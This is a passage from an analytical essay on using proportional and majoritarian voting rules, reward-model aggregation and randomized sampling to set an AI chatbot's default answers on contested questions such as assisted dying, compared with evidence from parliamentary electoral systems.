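Incoherence is a harder objection to answer. A chatbot that adds a moral note on abortion but not on assisted dying looks arbitrary, even if each default follows from a fair count. Saunders regards some incoherence as a natural drawback of sharing power, and suggests voting on closely connected decisions together. But if all five subjects are closely connected, a single vote would settle them all, leaving no separate decisions to share out.

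The method also protects only people who agree with each other. In the earlier example of five voters and three moral notes, majority rule left three of the five on the losing side of two subjects each. Thiele's rule still adds all three notes, because those three voters rarely agree with each other.

### Several views in one answer

A single answer could instead give each view space in proportion to its support. With the original three options and 20 sentences, that would mean eight sentences without moral caution, five with mild caution and seven urging the woman to reconsider. This fails the 40 people who wanted no caution, because the seven discouraging sentences would make the whole answer discouraging. Giving a view its share of the space doesn't work when the view is that the chatbot should leave something out.

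The method works better if the woman asks what people think about assisted dying. If 60% would allow it widely, 25% would allow it only for the terminally ill and 15% would forbid it, a twenty-sentence answer could give those views twelve, five and three sentences. Everyone who asks would see all three. But three sentences may be too few to explain the smallest group's reasons, and readers might assume that the views with more space have better arguments.

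Peters suggests that several models, each instructed to represent one person's views, could write a compromise document by voting on the text as it develops. If they vote on each fragment of a word, the majority can outvote a minority model halfway through a sentence. If they vote on whole sentences, two models will rarely propose the same one. A model that keeps losing may also stop voting for the view it represents. In Peters's example, a model told to use emojis stops voting for them after hundreds of words without any, because one would now look out of place.

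The most obvious danger is false balance on matters of fact. If a fifth of people believed that vaccines cause autism, a proportional answer would give a fifth of its space to a falsehood. Saunders excludes purely factual disputes from the case for lottery voting. Peters notes that raters' preferences mix judgements about which answer is correct with judgements about which one they like, and that majority rule might in theory produce more accurate answers than proportional rules.

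A defender can reply that only the discussion of values should be proportional, and that evidence should settle the rest. This reply works well for vaccines. Values and evidence are harder to separate on assisted dying, because people's beliefs about whether legalisation puts pressure on disabled patients may depend partly on their moral views. The chatbot should report the evidence on that point if it is clear, and say so if it is mixed, regardless of how many people hold each belief.

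### Extreme views and electoral thresholds

Suppose three people in a hundred want the chatbot to tell the woman that her father will go to hell. An exact lottery would give that answer in 30,000 of every million conversations. Many countries with proportional elections exclude very small parties by requiring a minimum share of the vote, which Saunders puts at around 5–10%. Germany generally requires 5%, while the Netherlands requires only enough votes for one of its 150 seats, about 0.67%. Saunders suggests that when a group decides by lottery, an option might need 10% support to have any chance. Amar suggests 1% for elections, mainly to stop people from voting for themselves in the hope of winning a seat.

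A quota sets a minimum group size. In *Of True and False Democracy*, his chapter defending Hare's scheme, Mill promises a representative to every minority large enough to be entitled to one. With three seats, that means a third of the voters, and with a hundred seats it means 1%. A developer who decides how many seats or questions to share out therefore also decides how small a group can be and still get a share.

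A threshold excludes views for being rare, whether or not they are wrong. A 10% threshold would admit a cruel answer with 12% support and exclude a reasonable one with 8%. Saunders argues that racist policies are unacceptable because they are unjust, and would be just as unacceptable if a majority voted for them. It is better to exclude such options however much support they have, as courts do when they strike down laws that violate rights. If the limits on a chatbot's behaviour already rule out abusive answers, the developer can safely set a lower threshold.

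### When a share makes no sense

If a fifth of voters wanted a chatbot to tell anyone who asked how to make a nerve agent, and the chatbot drew lots weighted by votes to decide each answer, somebody who asked ten times would have an 89% chance of getting the instructions. If only 1% of voters wanted this, somebody who asked a hundred times would still have a 63% chance. Letting each group of voters decide a share of the questions would be no safer if that fifth decided this one, and including a fifth of the instructions in every answer would be absurd.

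Amar saw the same problem with choosing a state governor by lottery. One eccentric among fifty legislators can do little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. A single dangerous answer can likewise do harm that thousands of refusals do not offset.

Refusals of this kind have to be the same in every conversation, so they can't vary in proportion to people's views. Seats on the body that writes the limits could still be allocated proportionally. Mill's version would give the fifth who want the instructions released a fifth of those seats. They could make their case there, and the other members could outvote them.

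## Whether one trained model can be proportional

Giving 30% of people 30% of the influence is harder in a trained model than on a panel, where a developer can allocate seats in proportion. A trained model applies one fixed set of learned parameters to every question, and the obvious ways of combining people's preferences into those parameters give minorities less than their share.

### Averaging people's weights

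In the Moral Machine, an online study, millions of people around the world judged pairs of outcomes for a self-driving car. In one pair, the car either hits a barrier and kills several young passengers or kills two elderly pedestrians on a crossing. Edmond Awad, one of the researchers, has said that the study's purpose was purely descriptive. But *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad and two of the study's other researchers also co-wrote a proposal for automating such decisions "by aggregating people's opinions on ethical dilemmas".

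In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues (2017) describe each outcome by a list of features and infer how much weight each person gives to each feature. They score an outcome for each person by multiplying each feature by that person's weight for it and adding the results. They then average everyone's weights to get a collective rule.

The same method could rank a chatbot's answers. On assisted dying, the features might be how much moral caution and legal detail an answer contains. A person's weights can be drawn as an arrow on a chart with one axis for each feature. The arrow's direction shows the person's priorities, so two people whose arrows point in opposite directions (180° apart) would rank the answers in reverse order. The arrow's length doesn't matter, because doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged.

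*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyzes how averaging affects two groups when the members of each group all agree. If the differences between answers are equally likely to point in any direction, the two groups disagree on a share of pairs of answers equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°, so groups 90° apart disagree on half of all pairs.

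Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and the groups are 90° apart. The average is 0.7 of the majority's arrow plus 0.3 of the minority's, which points about 23° away from the majority's. The minority therefore wins about 26% of the disputes (23/90). At 150°, the two arrows partly cancel and the minority wins only 12.5%. At 180°, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the majority's arrow, which points in the same direction, so the rule ranks every pair as the majority would and the minority wins no disputes.

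Averaging therefore comes closest to proportionality when the groups agree about most things. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real groups are not uniform, but argue that variation within groups would not remove the problem.

### When groups misreport their weights

These figures assume that everybody reports their weights honestly. A group could instead misreport its weights to pull the average towards what it wants. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true weights.

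With a 30% minority, the contest settles when the minority reports an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one and the majority reports an arrow tilted about 25° the other way. The two sideways pulls cancel exactly, and neither group can gain by changing its report. The majority then wins every dispute, even though honest reporting would have given the minority 26% of them at 90°. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins everything whenever such a stable outcome exists. For a minority with share α, one exists only if the angle between the groups' true weights is less than

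180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

which is about 155° for a minority of 30% and 125° for one of 45%. Beyond that angle, one group or the other always has a reason to change its report, so nobody can predict where the default would end up. The groups don't need to organise. According to an informal argument in the paper, it's enough that individuals know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the current average.

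Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule, which standard training roughly follows. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options, A, B and C. Of the voters, 30% prefer A, then B, then C; 45% prefer B, then A, then C; and 25% prefer C, then A, then B. A wins with a Borda score of 130 per hundred voters, against 120 for B. If the 45% falsely rank A last, its score falls to 85 and their favourite, B, wins.

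Taking the median weight for each feature separately removes any individual's reason to lie. But with two groups, the larger group's weight is always the median, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. A lottery that uses one randomly chosen person's weights is proportional and also gives no one a reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues note the old complaint that such a lottery leaves too much to chance.

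### The angular mean

Until recently it wasn't clear that any fixed set of weights could be proportional. *The End Justifies the Mean*, from May 2026, shows that one can. The angular mean is the arrow with the smallest total squared angle to everybody's arrows, whereas the ordinary average minimizes the total squared straight-line distance. If 70% of people share one arrow and 30% share another, the angular mean lies 30% of the way round from the majority's arrow to the minority's, so the minority wins 30% of the disputes at any angle below 180°.

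| Angle between groups | Disputes won, averaging | Disputes won, angular mean | All pairs matched, averaging | All pairs matched, angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 26% | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| 150° | 12.5% | 30% | 27% | 42% |
| 180° | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The last two columns count every pair on which the rule ranks the answers as the minority would, including pairs on which both groups agree. The theorem uses this more generous measure. For any number of groups, the angle between the angular mean and the arrow of a group with share α is at most (1 − α) × 180°, so the rule agrees with that group on at least a share α of all pairs in the long run.

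The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that some group is further away than that. The circle through the group's arrow and the supposed angular mean continues round to a point on the group's other side. A result from spherical geometry limits how far this new point can be from everyone else. The squared angles from the new point add up to less than those from the supposed mean, so the supposed mean can't be the angular mean.

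Counting all pairs makes the guarantee weak for small groups. If 10% of people agree with everyone else on half of all pairs, the rule can go against them in every dispute and still match them five times as often as the theorem requires. The theorem also treats people as one group only if their weights are identical, so forty people with similar but slightly different weights count as separate groups, each with a tiny entitlement.

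The result at 180° also depends on a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose 70% of people want more moral caution, 30% want less, and nobody cares how long an answer is. The angular mean points 54° away from the majority's arrow, so it gives caution a weight of about 0.59 and length a weight of about 0.81, either for or against longer answers. The minority wins when the difference in length happens to outweigh the difference in caution. This gives each group its proportional share of wins, but only because differences in length act as a lottery.

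That trick works only if length varies independently of caution. The theorem assumes that the features of the answers are spherically symmetric, meaning that no direction on the chart is more common than another. In real chatbot answers, more caution probably means more words. If the rule favoured length, the minority would then win less than 30%. The angular mean stayed proportional in simulations without the symmetry, but there is no guarantee that it always will.

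Proportionality in the long run also guarantees little about any one set of answers. When two groups disagree about which of two answers is better, any ranking goes entirely against one of them. With three or more answers in a batch, the researchers proved that no fixed set of weights can always give every group its expected share within the batch, because the answers may lie almost along a line, and then only one order and its reverse are possible. The shortfall shrinks as batches grow, which helps a charity ranking fifty possible recipients more than a person who reads a single answer.

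A rule that adapts within the batch can do better. Proportional Sequential Borda picks the Borda winner for first place, reduces the weight of the voters who contributed to that win, and repeats this for each lower place. Each group then agrees with the ranking on at least its share of the pairs in every batch, rounded down.

The researchers compared the rules on three sets of real preferences: the Moral Machine data, judgements about who should receive a donated kidney, and views on where a charity should send surplus food. The choice of rule hardly mattered in the original data. People's priorities were similar enough (on average 21° apart for the Moral Machine and about 60° for the others) that averaging gave nearly the same weights as the angular mean, and every rule easily met the standard.

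To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most. The scores below are for the worst-served person. A score of 1 means this person got exactly the share due to one participant.

| Two-feature data | Averaging | Angular mean | Borda | Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidney allocation | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
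| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

Averaging fails twice, and by a wide margin, since each of the 404 people in the kidney data is due only about 0.25% of the comparisons. But plain Borda beats the angular mean on two of the three datasets. The angular mean pulled clearly ahead of Borda only when the researchers selected small samples of people in sharply separated clusters. So the angular mean protects minorities in populations much more divided than those measured here. Assisted dying may well divide people that sharply, but these datasets can't show whether it does.

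### What comparisons reveal about group sizes

Calculating the angular mean requires every person's weights. A developer training a chatbot usually has only a few comparisons from each evaluator. Kim and colleagues asked how proportional a model can be from such data alone.

Exact proportionality is impossible, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Suppose there are three answers, P, Q and R. In one population, a third of people rank them P, Q, R, a third rank them Q, P, R, and a third rank them R, P, Q. In another, two-thirds rank them P, Q, R and the rest R, Q, P. In both, P beats Q, P beats R and Q beats R, each by two to one. But a third of the first population ranks Q first, and nobody in the second does. A lottery over first choices would have to treat the two populations differently, and a developer who sees only the comparisons can't tell them apart.

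The comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of people who put an answer first. Those people all prefer it to each of its rivals, so their share can't exceed the answer's share in its worst head-to-head contest. Kim and colleagues call this limit u, and their rule gives each answer with a probability proportional to its u. For the original hundred people and their three answers on assisted dying, the rule works out as follows.

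| Answer | First choices | Worst contest (u) | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no caution | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| B, brief note | 25% | 60% | 44% |
| C, strong discouragement | 35% | 35% | 26% |

The limits add up to 135%, so every answer gets at least 1/1.35, or 74%, of its proportional share. A and C get exactly this minimum, and B gets much more than its share because it does well in both of its contests. The resulting mixture is almost the same as the one standard training gives at β = 1 when the base model favours no answer. But the new rule's result doesn't depend on the base model, and the developer can calculate the 74% from the comparisons.

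In this example, the developer could do better by using the fact that the answers lie on a line. If everybody's preferences are single-peaked, the people who prefer A to B are exactly those who put A first, and the people who prefer C to B are exactly those who put C first. The developer can then work out the size of all three groups from the comparisons. The rule doesn't assume single-peaked preferences, which is safer when the answers have no natural order.

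The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. Suppose there are ten answers and people split 50–50 between every pair. These results give no reason to favour any answer, so the best guarantee comes from giving each 10%. But half of the people might put the same answer first while the other half put it last, and that answer would then get only a fifth of the 50% it is due. Kim and colleagues proved that with M answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share. With two answers, the limits add up to 100% and the rule is exactly proportional.

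A group gains less by misreporting its preferences under this rule than under averaging or Borda. A group with share w can get its favourite used in at most (1 + w)/2 of conversations. For a group of 30%, that worst case is 65%, which is still more than double its share.

### Why proportionality conflicts with majority rule

Proportionality in this sense requires every answer to get at least some fixed positive fraction of its share of first choices. No rule can do this and also always choose a Condorcet winner, however small the fraction. Suppose A and B are the only two options, and 60 people prefer B while 40 prefer A. A rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner has to give B in every conversation, so A gets none even though 40% of people prefer it.

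The proof needs only two options, so no refinement of the method can avoid the conflict. A developer can only choose a point between the two aims. Kim and colleagues add a setting that concentrates the model on the answers with the highest u. Zero leaves the rule unchanged, and higher values move it towards always picking the Condorcet winner where there is one.

They used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to measure how much proportionality lowers the win rate, which is how often people prefer the recommendation to a film picked at random. In each of 50 runs, the rules recommended films based on 100,000 comparisons. Proportionality is the smallest fraction of its due share that any film received.

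| Rule | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.778 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| New rule | 0.599 | 0.487 |

Under the new rule, the fans of every film got at least 49% of their due on average, but the quality of the recommendations fell to only modestly above that of random picks, which would score 0.5. The zeros for standard training are less informative than they look, because the version tested has no penalty for drifting from a base model. It therefore always recommends the single Borda winner and must score zero. A version with the penalty might have scored between zero and the new rule's result.

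The results with language models are weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on invented preferences among ten colours. Proportionality was 0.088, compared with 0.0000 for direct preference optimisation, a common training method that skips the separate reward model. But a model that named colours at random would have scored at least 0.1, because it would name each colour 10% of the time and no group can exceed 100% of the population.

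In a second test, 80% of simulated evaluators wanted answers that a young child could follow and 20% wanted answers that only a doctoral student could. Proportionality was 0.143 under the new rule and 0.132 under direct preference optimisation. The win rates suggest that the smaller group fell short, in which case it got the kind of answer it wanted only about 3% of the time. In a similar test with friendly and unfriendly answers, proportionality was higher, at 0.501 under the new rule and 0.379 under direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into types, and Kim and colleagues think its errors blurred the differences. They describe their findings as initial evidence, which seems right, because the theory is sound but nobody has yet trained a chatbot that comes close to proportionality.

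### Several reward models instead of one

A developer could also train several reward models instead of fitting everyone's preferences into one score. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models, each with its own weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the reward models that prefer the first answer have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 60% of people prefer B to A, the reward models that prefer B should have 60% of the weight. The method doesn't require information about who the evaluators are or which groups they belong to.

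A small set of reward models can come reasonably close to being proportional. If a developer could give a reward model to each of *k* people drawn at random, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4*k*), so with 25 people the typical error would be at most ten percentage points. In practice nobody can observe a person's complete preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general. The researchers therefore build the set step by step. They train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, adjust the weights, and repeat.

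In tests on four datasets, using versions of Llama-3-8B, sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model could, and the gains levelled off at about six. The comparison assigns a single reward model's whole vote to whichever answer it scores higher. In practice, the scores also show how close the two answers are, so the advantage over ordinary practice is probably smaller. Two of the datasets had only about four people rating each pair, and another used models as raters. The method also needs the original vote shares, which many developers discard.

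Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee proportional first choices, for the same reason that exact proportionality failed earlier. Take the population in which a third of people put each of P, Q and R first. Suppose one reward model ranks the answers P, Q, R and has two-thirds of the weight, and another ranks them R, Q, P and has one-third. Together they match the population's preferences on every pair exactly. But neither puts Q first, so a chatbot built on them might never give the favourite answer of a third of the population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the remedy is to ask people for full rankings or for their favourite of several answers.

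The developer then trains a separate version of the chatbot with each reward model and decides how to use them. The software could show the user every version's answer, merge the answers into one statement, pick the version that best fits a preference the user has declared, or draw a version at random according to the weights. The researchers recommend the random draw mainly for creative work. For highly contested questions, they doubt that mirroring the population is appropriate at all, and think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer. They add that a seemingly neutral answer can still be framed in a slanted way.

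### Whether a model can draw lots

Telling a single model to give A in 40% of conversations, B in 25% and C in 35% would be simpler and cheaper than running several versions of a chatbot, but current models are surprisingly bad at following such instructions.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer "A" with 70% probability and "B" with 30%. It answered "A" in all 200 separate calls, though it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution instead. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it switched to "B", so the instruction affected its answer, but it still gave only the more likely one. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's choice of words, couldn't fix this. On some tasks, the model gave one answer such a high probability that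 a 70–30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

The training that turns a base model into a chatbot seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues measured how much of a model's output would have to change to match the target proportions. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage, the figure was 24% for the base model and rose to 32%, 41% and 44% over the three later stages. Extra training on computer code, without instructions, did not have this effect on another model. One model they tested showed the same problem even though it had reportedly been trained only on example answers, not on human feedback. Changing the aggregation rule would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

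Models newer than GPT-4o fail too. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3 Flash inspected its least favoured server 3.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so about 0.1% of the time. In another test, changing the order of the options changed which ones the models favoured. If a chatbot itself drew lots to choose its answer on assisted dying, the result might depend on the order in which the developer listed the options.

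A model can learn to do better. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, have a small model answer the same request 64 times and reward each answer according to how rare it was. An answer's reward is

2 × (target share − share of the other 63 answers that were the same)

If A should come up 40% of the time and half of the other answers are A, an A scores 2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.2. Giving the whole batch one score for its overall accuracy doesn't work, because the usual training method compares the scores of answers within a batch, and these would all be the same.

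The researchers trained the model on drawing coloured balls from an urn and on answering opinion questions with the percentages found in particular countries. On new questions of both kinds, training removed 80% to 92% of the error. It removed 61% to 72% on a task the model had never seen, choosing books in line with the stated preferences of demographic groups. When the researchers left out the percentages and the model had to infer them from context, such as a respondent's country, training still removed 56% to 69% of the error. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 2.1 points.

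These tasks have at most six short answers, and the model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is still far from proportional advice to a grieving family. The trained model also still handles very unlikely answers poorly. For a coin that should have landed heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a 68% probability before training and 4% after, which is still eight times too high. That would be a large error for a default that only a few people want.

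For now, a developer who wanted a lottery would do better to run the draw outside the model. Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models can turn a random number supplied by software into the right choice, at least when the conversion is simple. The software could also make the choice itself and tell the model which answer to give in that conversation: A, B or C. An auditor could then check the proportions by counting the draws, without sorting thousands of free-text answers into types.

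## What elections show about winner-take-all and proportional systems

Nobody has yet used a proportional rule to set a chatbot's defaults for long enough to judge the results, but democracies have elected parliaments under both majoritarian and proportional rules for over a century. Political scientists have measured how far parties' seat shares depart from their vote shares, and how closely the resulting governments match what citizens want. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

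### Two families of electoral system

In a majoritarian system, the candidates with the most votes win and the rest get nothing. In the most common version, often called first past the post, each district has one seat, which goes to the candidate with the most votes there. A proportional system fills several seats per district, usually from party lists, so that a party with 30% of the votes gets about 30% of the seats. Some countries mix the two. Bormann and Golder, in *Elections, Electoral Systems, and Electoral Integrity*, report that almost 70% of democratic legislative elections in the 1920s used proportional rules, compared with slightly over half in the 2010s.

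The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in the 1950s that single-seat districts favour two large parties for two reasons. The mechanical effect is that a party that comes second or third in every district wins no seats, however many votes it gets. The strategic effect, which Duverger called psychological, is that voters and politicians expect this and abandon small parties for larger ones. After New Zealand changed from single-seat districts to proportional representation in the 1990s, multi-party parliaments and coalition governments replaced its two-party parliaments.

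The strategic effect could decide a vote on assisted dying, because the default would depend on how people expect others to vote. Suppose the hundred people each cast one vote, and an opinion poll beforehand puts A (no moral caution) on 40, C (strong discouragement) on 35 and B (a brief note) on 25. If B's supporters see it in last place and switch to their second choices, 15 go to A and 10 to C, and A wins by 55 to 45, although B would have beaten either rival head to head. But if C's supporters switch to B first to stop A, B wins by 60 to 40.

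*Representation in Context* (Powell, 2013) draws on work by the political scientist Gary Cox to explain when voters strategically abandon options that seem unlikely to win. Voters must share roughly the same information about who can win, so this effect is often weak in new democracies. Evaluators who compare two chatbot answers see no polls and have no hopeless option to abandon. Strategic voting is therefore a bigger concern for a public ballot on AI defaults than for training on human feedback.

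### The Gallagher index

Disproportionality is the gap between the shares of support that options receive and the shares of the result they get. The most widely used measure is the index that the political scientist Michael Gallagher published in 1991. Gallagher's *Electoral systems web site* gives its value for 1,600 elections in 149 countries. If v is a party's percentage of the votes and s its percentage of the seats, the index is

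√(½ × the sum of (v − s)² over all parties)

Zero means every party got exactly its share. Because the formula squares each gap, one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

The British general election of July 2024 shows how a winner-take-all system can turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats. Labour won 9.7 million of 28.8 million valid votes, according to UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*, and 411 of the 650 seats.

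| Party | Votes | Seats | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 33.7% | 63.2% | 29.5 | 870 |
| Conservative | 23.7% | 18.6% | 5.1 | 26 |
| Reform UK | 14.3% | 0.8% | 13.5 | 182 |
| Liberal Democrat | 12.2% | 11.1% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Green | 6.7% | 0.6% | 6.1 | 37 |

Half the sum of the last column is about 558, and the square root of that is 23.6, close to the 24.0 that Europe Elects (2024), a group that tracks European polls and elections, calculated for the whole election. The previous British election scored 11.8, and no other national parliament in Europe scored above 13. The most recent scores in Trinity College Dublin's *Election indices*, a 2024 edition of Gallagher's figures, are 1.1 for Denmark and 1.9 for Austria, which use proportional rules, and 13.4 for Canada, which uses first past the post.

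Miori and Green show in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* that Labour doubled its seats in 2024 while its share of the vote rose by only 1.6 percentage points, and that fewer people voted for it than in 2019. The share of its votes that went to losing candidates fell from half in 2019 to 22% in 2024. Reform UK took votes from the Conservatives, which lowered the number of votes Labour needed to win in many districts, much as two wordings of the same option can split its support in a plurality vote. Supporters of Labour and the Liberal Democrats also voted tactically for whichever of the two could beat the Conservatives locally. Reform UK got more votes than the Liberal Democrats but won only five seats to their 72, because its votes were spread more thinly.

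Labour would have won about 221 seats and no majority if seats had been exactly proportional to votes, according to the BBC's *Biggest-ever gap between number of votes and MPs hits Reform and Greens*. The BBC adds that people might well have voted differently under another system, and the tactical voting makes that likely. The index compares seats with the votes people cast, which may not reflect their preferences.

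That limitation also affects the poll example. If everyone votes sincerely and A becomes the default, the index is 52. If B's supporters vote for other options instead and A wins by 55 to 45, the index is 45. The default is the same and nobody is happier with it, but the result looks more proportional because 25 people no longer vote for their first choice.

### Scoring the assisted-dying defaults

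When the index is applied to a default, first choices count as votes and the share of conversations counts as seats. If A is the default, it has 40% of first choices and 100% of conversations, so the gaps are 60, 25 and 35. Half the sum of their squares is 2,725, whose square root is 52. If B is the default, the gaps are 40, 75 and 35, and the index is 65. The next table lists these scores with the average distance between people's favourites and the chatbot's answer, with A, B and C one step apart as before. The row for standard training uses the earlier result for β = 1 (30% A, 45% B and 25% C).

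| Default | Gallagher index | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 52 | 0.95 |
| Always B | 65 | 0.75 |
| Always C | 57 | 1.05 |
| Lottery by first choices | 0 | 0.94 |
| Standard training, β = 1 | 17 | 0.89 |

B is the default closest to people overall, but it is also the most disproportional in the table. Even C, which loses to both other options head to head, scores better on the index. When one option gets every conversation, the choice of winner affects the index only through that option's share of first choices. The index falls as that share rises, so the plurality winner always has the lowest score of any single default. The index doesn't include second choices, so the 60 people who prefer B to A make no difference to it.

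One should be careful about setting these scores beside those of parliaments. *Disproportionality is Sensitive to the Number of Parties* (2026) proves that the index can't reach 100 when votes are divided. Its ceiling, as a percentage, is

100 × √((N + 1) / (2N))

where N is the effective number of parties, which one finds by squaring each party's share of the vote, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. For the hundred people N is 2.9, so the ceiling is 82, and only a default that nobody put first could reach it. The ceiling for Britain in 2024 was about 78. On this basis B's score is almost 80% of the maximum and Britain's is about 30%.

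A single default also scores high partly because it can't be divided. The nearest political equivalent is an election in which one party wins every seat, as one party did in Barbados in 2022, when there were 30 seats. The index was only 29 because that party had about 70% of the votes. A winner-take-all default would need similar support to get a low score. If people split 40, 25 and 35 percent on a question, any single answer will score badly, so a developer who wants a low score has to vary the answer between conversations.

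### Two routes to the median citizen

Few defenders of majoritarian elections care much about the Gallagher index, which measures how far parties' seat shares differ from their vote shares. They expect such differences and judge the system by the government it produces. Powell made their disagreement with supporters of proportional elections explicit in a 2000 book that distinguishes a majoritarian vision of democracy from a proportional one.

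In the majoritarian vision, as Bormann and Golder describe it, voters choose between two teams of politicians. The winning team carries out the programme it ran on, and voters judge the results at the next election. Minorities have no influence on policy until then, but they can win power by persuading enough people to change sides. In the proportional vision, voters choose agents who bargain on behalf of many groups. Every group should always have influence in proportion to its size, and the majority can change from one question to the next.

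Majoritarian and proportional systems can both lead to policies near the median citizen. Under majoritarian rules, Duverger's effects leave two main parties, competition draws them towards the middle as in Downs's model, and the winner governs from there. Under proportional rules, many parties enter parliament, and the one in the middle is hard to leave out of a coalition because neither side has a majority without it. Powell notes that the majoritarian route looks at least as good in theory, and researchers have spent three decades testing whether it is in practice.

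### The dispute over congruence

Congruence is how close a government's position is to its citizens' positions, and most studies compare the government with the median citizen on a left–right scale. Researchers estimate these positions in two main ways. One is to code how much of each party's manifesto supports left-wing or right-wing policies, then infer the median voter's position from how people voted, which Powell admits takes "some heroic assumptions". The other is to ask voters in surveys to place themselves and the parties on the same scale.

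Powell gives survey results for the distance between the government and the median citizen in 20 older democracies, mostly from elections between 2001 and 2006. The scale has ten points, and the greatest likely distance is about 5. Among countries that elect their lower houses from single-member districts, the distance was 0.07 in Canada, 0.24 in Britain and 1.96 in Australia. Among countries with proportional rules, it was 0.53 in Finland and 2.18 in Denmark. The average is about 1.1 for the five countries that Powell classes as having single-member districts and 1.4 for the other fifteen, but the differences within each group are much larger than the difference between the averages.

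Several earlier studies, however, found that governments under proportional rules were closer to the median citizen on average. These studies began with a 1994 article by John Huber and Powell and covered 1945 to the mid-1990s. Majoritarian rules required more conditions to produce a government close to the median: there had to be two main parties, both had to move to the middle, and the party nearest the median had to win. If any of these conditions failed, one party could govern alone from a position far from most voters.

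In 2006 André Blais and Marc Bodet used the newer surveys, which began in the late 1990s, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of system. Golder and Stramski reached a similar conclusion in *Ideological congruence and electoral institutions* (2010). They also showed that the answer can depend on how congruence is defined. A government at the median may still be far from many citizens if opinion is widely spread, so they considered measuring its average distance from all citizens, or dividing that average by how spread out opinion is. *Electoral Systems and Citizen-Elite Ideological Congruence* (2018), Golder and Ferland's review of the dispute, reports that citizens' views are less spread out in majoritarian countries. Without the division, a government there gets a smaller average distance even if it is no closer to the median.

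Golder and Stramski compared the whole spread of opinion among legislators with that among citizens. Parliaments elected under proportional systems were more representative by this measure, but the governments they produced were not noticeably closer to citizens' opinions.

Coalition bargaining can explain how the advantage disappears. Suppose the hundred people elect a parliament of 100 seats, with 40 for a party at A, 25 for a party at B and 35 for a party at C. The parliament matches the public exactly, but the party at B can't govern alone. If it joins the party at A and they compromise in proportion to their seats, the government's position is 25/65, or about 0.4. If it joins the party at C, the position is about 1.6. The median is 1, so either coalition is more than half a step away from it.

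### Powell's explanation and the reply to it

Powell accepted the new results but thought the world had changed in the 1990s. The proposed cause was polarisation, the distance between parties, weighted by their size. When the parties are close together, any electoral rule produces a government near the middle. When they are far apart, a majoritarian election gives all the power to one party far from the median, whereas under proportional rules a party near the median may still be in the coalition and moderate it.

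In Britain in 1950, the median voter was at 68 on a 100-point scale based on manifestos, where higher numbers are further left, and the victorious Labour Party was at 90. By 1959 the Conservatives had accepted much of Labour's programme, including public housing and the National Health Service, and moved close to the median. In 1983 the two large parties were about 70 points apart, so whichever won would have been at least 30 points from the median voter. By 2001 both had moved back to the middle. Powell suggests that proportional rules would have brought the government closer to the median voter in 1983. The Conservatives won about 42% of the vote, so they would have needed a coalition partner, probably a party near the centre. Powell concedes that this assumes the parties and votes would have been the same under proportional rules, which is doubtful.

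Powell tested the idea more widely using manifestos from 327 elections in developed democracies between the end of the Second World War and 2003. On a ten-point scale, each extra point of polarisation was associated with a government 0.32 points further from the median under proportional rules and 0.53 points further under majoritarian ones. A separate set of 52 elections with survey data showed a similar pattern, but only ten of them were majoritarian, and the difference between the two kinds of rule was not quite statistically significant.

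Powell then looked at 84 elections in the five parliamentary countries with single-member districts: Australia, Britain, Canada, France and, until 1996, New Zealand. On the 100-point scale, their governments were on average about 15 points from the median voter in 1946–1955, 8 points in the following decade and 6 in 1996–2003. Once Powell took polarisation into account, none of the differences between decades was statistically significant. By this account, majoritarian governments had caught up with proportional ones because their party systems had become less polarised.

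The evidence fits, but it explains less than it seems to. If two parties of equal size stand equally far from the median on opposite sides, the polarisation of the party system and the winner's distance from the median are nearly the same quantity, so a strong link between them in majoritarian countries is almost built into the measures. Most studies that Golder and Ferland review also find that majoritarian rules draw parties together, which suggests that polarisation itself depends on the electoral rule. Powell's attempts to explain why parties polarise did not account for the changes in Britain, which seemed to depend on struggles between party leaders and activists.

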